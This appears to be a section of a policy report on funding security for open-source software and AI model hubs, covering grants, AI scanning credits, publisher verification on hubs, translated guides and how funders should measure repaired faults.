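A tool like the release kit needs years of upkeep. Suppose the upkeep costs $60,000 a year and the kit saves each of 2,000 builders five hours. At $40 an hour, they save $400,000 in total. But each builder gains only $200, so none would pay for the upkeep alone, and each can use the kit free if somebody else pays. People who download the safer models also benefit without paying. Markets therefore underfund security tools even when the tools are worth several times what they cost.

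Public package registries such as PyPI serve trillions of downloads a year, yet many depend on donated computing credits and teams of two or three people, according to ITPro's *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries*. GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others have signed a pledge that calls for large commercial users to pay, while individuals and small organisations keep free access. That's a sensible way to divide the cost, but the pledge doesn't set prices.

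Maintainers' security work is growing. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Infosecurity Magazine in August that its security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* reports 88,601 new CVEs by 29 October, already above Gamblin's forecast of 70,135 for the whole year.

### What the grants pay for

Alpha-Omega is a Linux Foundation project that pays for security work on the open-source software that others depend on most. By March 2026 it had made more than 70 grants totaling over $20 million, according to the Linux Foundation, or an average of roughly $285,000 per grant. Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* says the project paid out over $7 million in 2025. About half went to security engineers at large foundations, $1.75 million to package registries and $1.25 million to more than 60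 audits.

OpenSSF (2026) gives a lower figure of $5.8 million for the same year, so the two figures probably cover different things. It also reports that focused security work led to 52 fixed vulnerabilities. If the audits led to all 52 fixes, each cost about $24,000, although an audit can also produce tests and advice that prevent later faults.

In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others promised another $12.5 million, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, said in the announcement that grants alone wouldn't solve the problems AI tools are causing for security teams, which need people to check the reports.

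Alpha-Omega has paid for security engineers in software communities since May. Its *SEIRs* counts 26 engineers in 11 communities and estimates that they will deal with about 7,300 findings in six months. That estimate is extrapolated from short surveys, and it includes rejected reports as well as repaired faults. Drupal, a system for building websites, offers better evidence. It published 256 security advisories between June and October, more than in the previous 30 months combined, and an advisory usually comes with a corrected version of the software.

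GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund makes much smaller grants. According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era*, each project gets $10,000, with $6,000 paid during three weeks of training and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, six and 12 months later. Holding back 40% of the money gives maintainers a reason to continue after the training. In its first three sessions, the fund paid $1.38 million to 138 projects. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports that these projects issued 191 new CVEs and dealt with more than 600 leaked secrets. The fourth session included several AI projects, among them LangChain and ONNX, as well as the CycloneDX Python library, a general software tool that helps other programs write bills of materials.

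Governments can pay too. Germany's federally funded Sovereign Tech Agency funds specific work that it agrees on with the maintainers of basic open-source software. It had invested more than €23 million in about 60 projects by mid-2025, and its investments start at €50,000. A public fund can support software that no company considers its own responsibility, but its budget depends on the next government.

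The example team would probably get none of this money. Alpha-Omega chooses projects partly by a criticality score and a Harvard census of important software, and a fine-tuned recipe assistant wouldn't rank on either. The team still benefits when a grant pays to secure software it uses. For instance, Alpha-Omega funded a completed audit of vLLM, a free program for running language models on a server.

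### Gifts of computing credits and AI scanners

AI companies gave much larger amounts in 2026, mostly as credits for their own models. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, its strongest family of models for finding vulnerabilities. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source developers, again in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

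Together with the $12.5 million in grants, these promises come to about $151 million, and nearly nine tenths of that is credits. Credits can pay for a scan, but they can't pay a volunteer to take a day off work and review the results. They also cost the giver less than their list price and bring it new users.

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Neither figure shows how many have been fixed. Anthropic (2026) admits that Glasswing hasn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

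In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. For each fault, it sends maintainers a description, a demonstration of how to exploit it and a proposed patch, none of which a human has reviewed. In Anthropic's own test of 97 serious findings, reviewers confirmed 85, 11 were duplicates and only one was false, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic OSS Scanner cerca i bug nel codice open source*. The proposed patches should save maintainers time, but maintainers still have to read each one.

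OpenAI chose to scan the Linux kernel, spending $1.21 million in credits and finding 948 flaws that could let a user gain extra privileges, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. That is about $1,300 per flaw, including a draft patch. Kernel maintainers had fixed 61 of the flaws by the time OpenAI finished and were still working through the rest when TechRadar wrote the article.

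| Programme | What a project gets | Reported result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | Grants, audits or a security engineer | 52 vulnerabilities in 2025 | Repairs |
| GitHub's fund | $10,000 and training | 191 CVEs and over 600 leaked secrets | Published flaws and resolved leaks |
| Sovereign Tech Agency | €50,000 or more for agreed work | About 60 projects | Investments |
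| Anthropic's open-source scans | Reports of faults | 5,500 vulnerabilities | Discoveries |
| OpenAI's kernel scan | Reports and draft patches | 948 flaws | Discoveries, some already fixed |

Fixing flaws costs more than finding them, and a funder who pays only for scans adds to the maintainers' backlog. Each gift of scanning credits should therefore include cash for the people who review and release the fixes. The scanners can find faults in code, such as a training script or a program that loads models, but they won't find a backdoor in a model's weights or an unsafe answer about canning.

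### The most-used models or the builders with least help

On Hugging Face, 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of the downloads, so the average repository in that group gets about 8,000 times as many downloads as the average repository outside it. At one hour per repository, 1,000 hours of security review would cover, on average, about 2.2% of all downloads if the repositories were picked at random from the top group, and less than 0.0003% if they were picked from the rest.

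Starting with the most downloaded models makes sense for a funder who wants to protect users, but many of those models come from companies that can pay for their own reviews. Download counts also miss some of the risks to small builders. A malicious base model can steal a hobbyist's passwords even if nobody downloads the hobbyist's own model. Some small builders will also become popular later, when their habits are harder to change.

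How widely hubs should offer each kind of help depends on what it costs to reach one more builder. The refusal tests would cost about $110,000 for the top group and another $7.3 million for the remaining 2.9 million repositories, which account for only 0.8% of downloads. A prompt on the upload page costs almost nothing extra for each new builder. Hubs should give automatic help to everyone and reserve human reviews for models with many users.

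The group between these two deserves more attention. It includes about 380,000 repositories, or 13% of the total, that have at least 200 lifetime downloads but fall outside the top 1.5%. These repositories have some real users, and many of their builders probably have no security specialist. Funders could offer these builders a subsidised test or an hour with an expert, starting with those whose models others have fine-tuned or converted.

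### Developers whom English-language programmes miss

Translations often arrive late, if at all. The Linux Foundation announced the $12.5 million in English on 17 March, and its Japanese version is dated 21 April. A five-week delay matters little for a press release, but it could make a warning about a malicious model useless.

Chinese-language guides would also help people outside China, because Chinese models account for 41% of Hugging Face's downloads, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). ModelScope and other hubs need their own prompts, because a builder who never uses Hugging Face won't benefit from its scans or its offer to convert old files.

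| Who is missed | Best channel | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who don't work in English | Translated guides and error messages | A two-page guide with tested commands | Translations go out of date |
| Users of ModelScope and other hubs | Prompts at upload | An offer to convert pickle files, and a reminder to add a contact address | Each hub has to agree |
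| People who run models through Ollama or LM Studio | The local program itself | A warning when a model is withdrawn or its template changes | Copies under new names can escape a list of known files |
| Groups without paid computing power | A shared testing service | Free refusal and attack tests before release | The service sees unpublished models |
| Students and first-time builders | Free courses and university partnerships | Practice on a real release | Students leave after the course |

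Translating a guide needn't cost much. If translators charge 12 cents a word, a 2,000-word guide costs $240 per language, or $2,400 for ten. Someone who builds models in that language should test every step, because a translator may not notice that a command no longer works. Each translation should show its date and the version of the English text it follows.

Local programs can reach people who never open a model card. Ollama downloads a model with a short command, so a warning on the model's hub page doesn't help Ollama's users. Hubs could share a list of the hashes of withdrawn files, and local programs could check it during updates. After the GGUF attack in November, this check could have flagged the copy left in Ollama's library if that file was identical to one Hugging Face had disabled.

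A testing service would help teams that can't afford 117 dollars for a round of tests. At that price, one million dollars of computing power would pay for about 8,500 rounds, excluding staff costs. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for 100 million dollars of computing power after the July attack, and that OpenAI hadn't agreed by the end of that month. One percent of such a gift would be enough for a useful trial. The service should delete each model after testing and let builders choose whether to publish the results.

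University courses can turn training into finished work. A class of 30 students in groups of three could test models from ten small builders in one term, with a teacher checking the results. This would give the university realistic exercises and the builders an outside review. OpenSSF already runs a similar scheme for software, and its *Apply Now* (2026) offers 12-week mentorships in nine security projects from January 2027. OpenSSF also has free courses on secure AI development and on finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI, which suit people who can study alone in English.

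### Whether hubs should verify contributors

Anyone can publish on an open platform, including attackers. In November 2026 Irene Solaiman, who heads public policy at Hugging Face, warned that repeated attacks could force open AI platforms to restrict access, according to the French technology site Clubic. Platforms could allow only verified members to publish, or check developers' profiles before unlocking some features. Solaiman fears that open-source AI will close just as it has gained so much public support.

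There is a reasonable case for checking publishers' identities. A ban has little effect on an attacker who can open another account in minutes, and a verified name gives victims and investigators someone to contact. Checks might also discourage people from publishing models for harmful uses. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. But whether the hub allows such a model depends on its content rules, not on who published it.

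Identity checks don't stop attackers who use stolen accounts. The attackers who targeted LiteLLM in October used tokens belonging to real engineers, who would have passed any identity check. Criminals can also buy verified accounts or borrow someone's documents.

Identity checks would mostly burden honest developers. Some publish under a pseudonym because their employer forbids side projects, or because their government might punish them for a model about a banned subject. Others have no documents that a foreign company accepts. Malicious models are also rare in the available counts. Düzgün's scan, for example, found five among 226,310 GGUF repositories, although it surely missed some attacks. A check that wrongly rejected 1% of the honest repositories would turn away about 2,260 of them to stop at most the five known malicious ones.

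Hubs have several options between an open door and an identity card:

- Let anyone publish plain weights in safetensors, but review Python files, scripts and unusual chat templates from new accounts before others can download them.
- Keep new accounts off the trending list for two weeks, and hold any repository whose name closely resembles a well-known model.
- Let a pseudonymous developer build a record through a passkey, a stable signing account and a history of clean releases.
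- Start closer checks when a model becomes popular, because one mistake then affects many more people.

The first option is the best place to start because it targets files that can run code or give instructions to an agent. The forged Privacy Filter depended on a script, and JFrog's fake Llama model depended on remote code. Most builders of ordinary models wouldn't notice the rule. It would delay some honest work on new architectures, so hubs should promise a decision within a day or two and let people appeal. Hubs would also have to repeat the review when files change, because the GGUF attackers added their templates days after the first upload.

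Better control of tokens doesn't exclude anyone. GitHub revoked old npm publishing tokens and limited the lifetime of new ones. Zach Steindler, an engineer at GitHub, says platforms can improve security without restricting contributors. Hugging Face has expanded its monitoring and now replaces administrators' tokens more often. Solaiman concedes that some platforms can't afford that kind of monitoring, so paying for it would be another good use of grants.

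This dispute is separate from the argument over whether governments should restrict open weights. Dozens of companies urged the US government in July not to ban them (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). But a country could keep open weights legal while every large hub quietly made it harder for unknown people to publish them.

### Relying on one hub

Most of the channels above work best through Hugging Face, which says it has more than 18 million users. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. Nvidia promised to preserve users' choice of models, cloud services and infrastructure and not to require its own hardware, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). It is too early to judge how well Nvidia will keep these promises.

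The sale could help small builders, because Nvidia can afford more scanning and staff. But Nvidia also publishes models, so it would control the search results and trending list where its competitors' models appear. It might also change the free storage that hobbyists depend on. Even under a neutral owner, an outage or break-in at one dominant hub affects almost everyone at once.

A second free hub is a better backup than self-hosting, which is expensive. If the example team left its hub, hosted its own 16 GB model and paid 5 cents for each gigabyte sent, 1,000 downloads would cost $800. The team can instead upload the same signed folder to ModelScope in an evening, and users can verify it there with the same signature. The team should list both hub addresses on its own website.

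Funders can reduce the dependence too. They should require that the tools they pay for work with at least two hubs and with files on an ordinary disk. A shared format for scan results and withdrawal notices would let a small hub reuse work that Hugging Face has done. Some public money should go to mirrors of important models at universities or national computing centres.

### Counting protected releases and repaired faults

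OpenSSF reports nearly 20,000 enrolments in its free courses in 2025. This shows demand, but someone can enrol without finishing the first lesson or ever publishing a model, so funders should also track what people do after they enrol.

| Easy to count | More useful |
|---|---|
| Course sign-ups | Participants' releases that meet a published standard |
| Money promised | Money paid to people who review and release fixes |
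| Vulnerabilities found | Faults repaired in a public version, and the median time taken |
| Corrected versions published | Share of downloads that go to the corrected version after 30 days |
| Visits to a guide | First-time users of a safe practice, by language and hub |

A model release could count as protected if the weights are in safetensors, the signature verifies, the model card reports tests on those exact files, and someone answers the contact address. Funders should count these releases by builder to see whether small teams benefit, and by download to see how many users do.

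Measuring a security course's effect requires a comparison group. Suppose a course costs $50,000 and attracts 1,000 sign-ups, or $50 each. Six months later, 100 participants have each released a model, and 60 of those releases meet the standard. If 35 of 100 similar releases by people outside the course also meet it, the course probably produced about 25 extra releases that meet the standard, at $2,000 each. The true effect may be smaller, because people who choose a security course are likely to be more careful already.

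A hub can run a fairer test by showing a new upload prompt to a random half of its new builders for a month, then comparing their releases with those of the other half. The test costs little and would quickly show whether a prompt works in Portuguese as well as in English.

Counts of repaired faults and advisories can mislead. A team could split one repair into five small ones, and a programme that finds more old faults will report more advisories even as the software gets safer. Funders should weight repairs by severity and have someone independent check a sample. They could also withhold part of each grant until the corrected version is public, much as GitHub's fund does with its last two payments until the check-ins.
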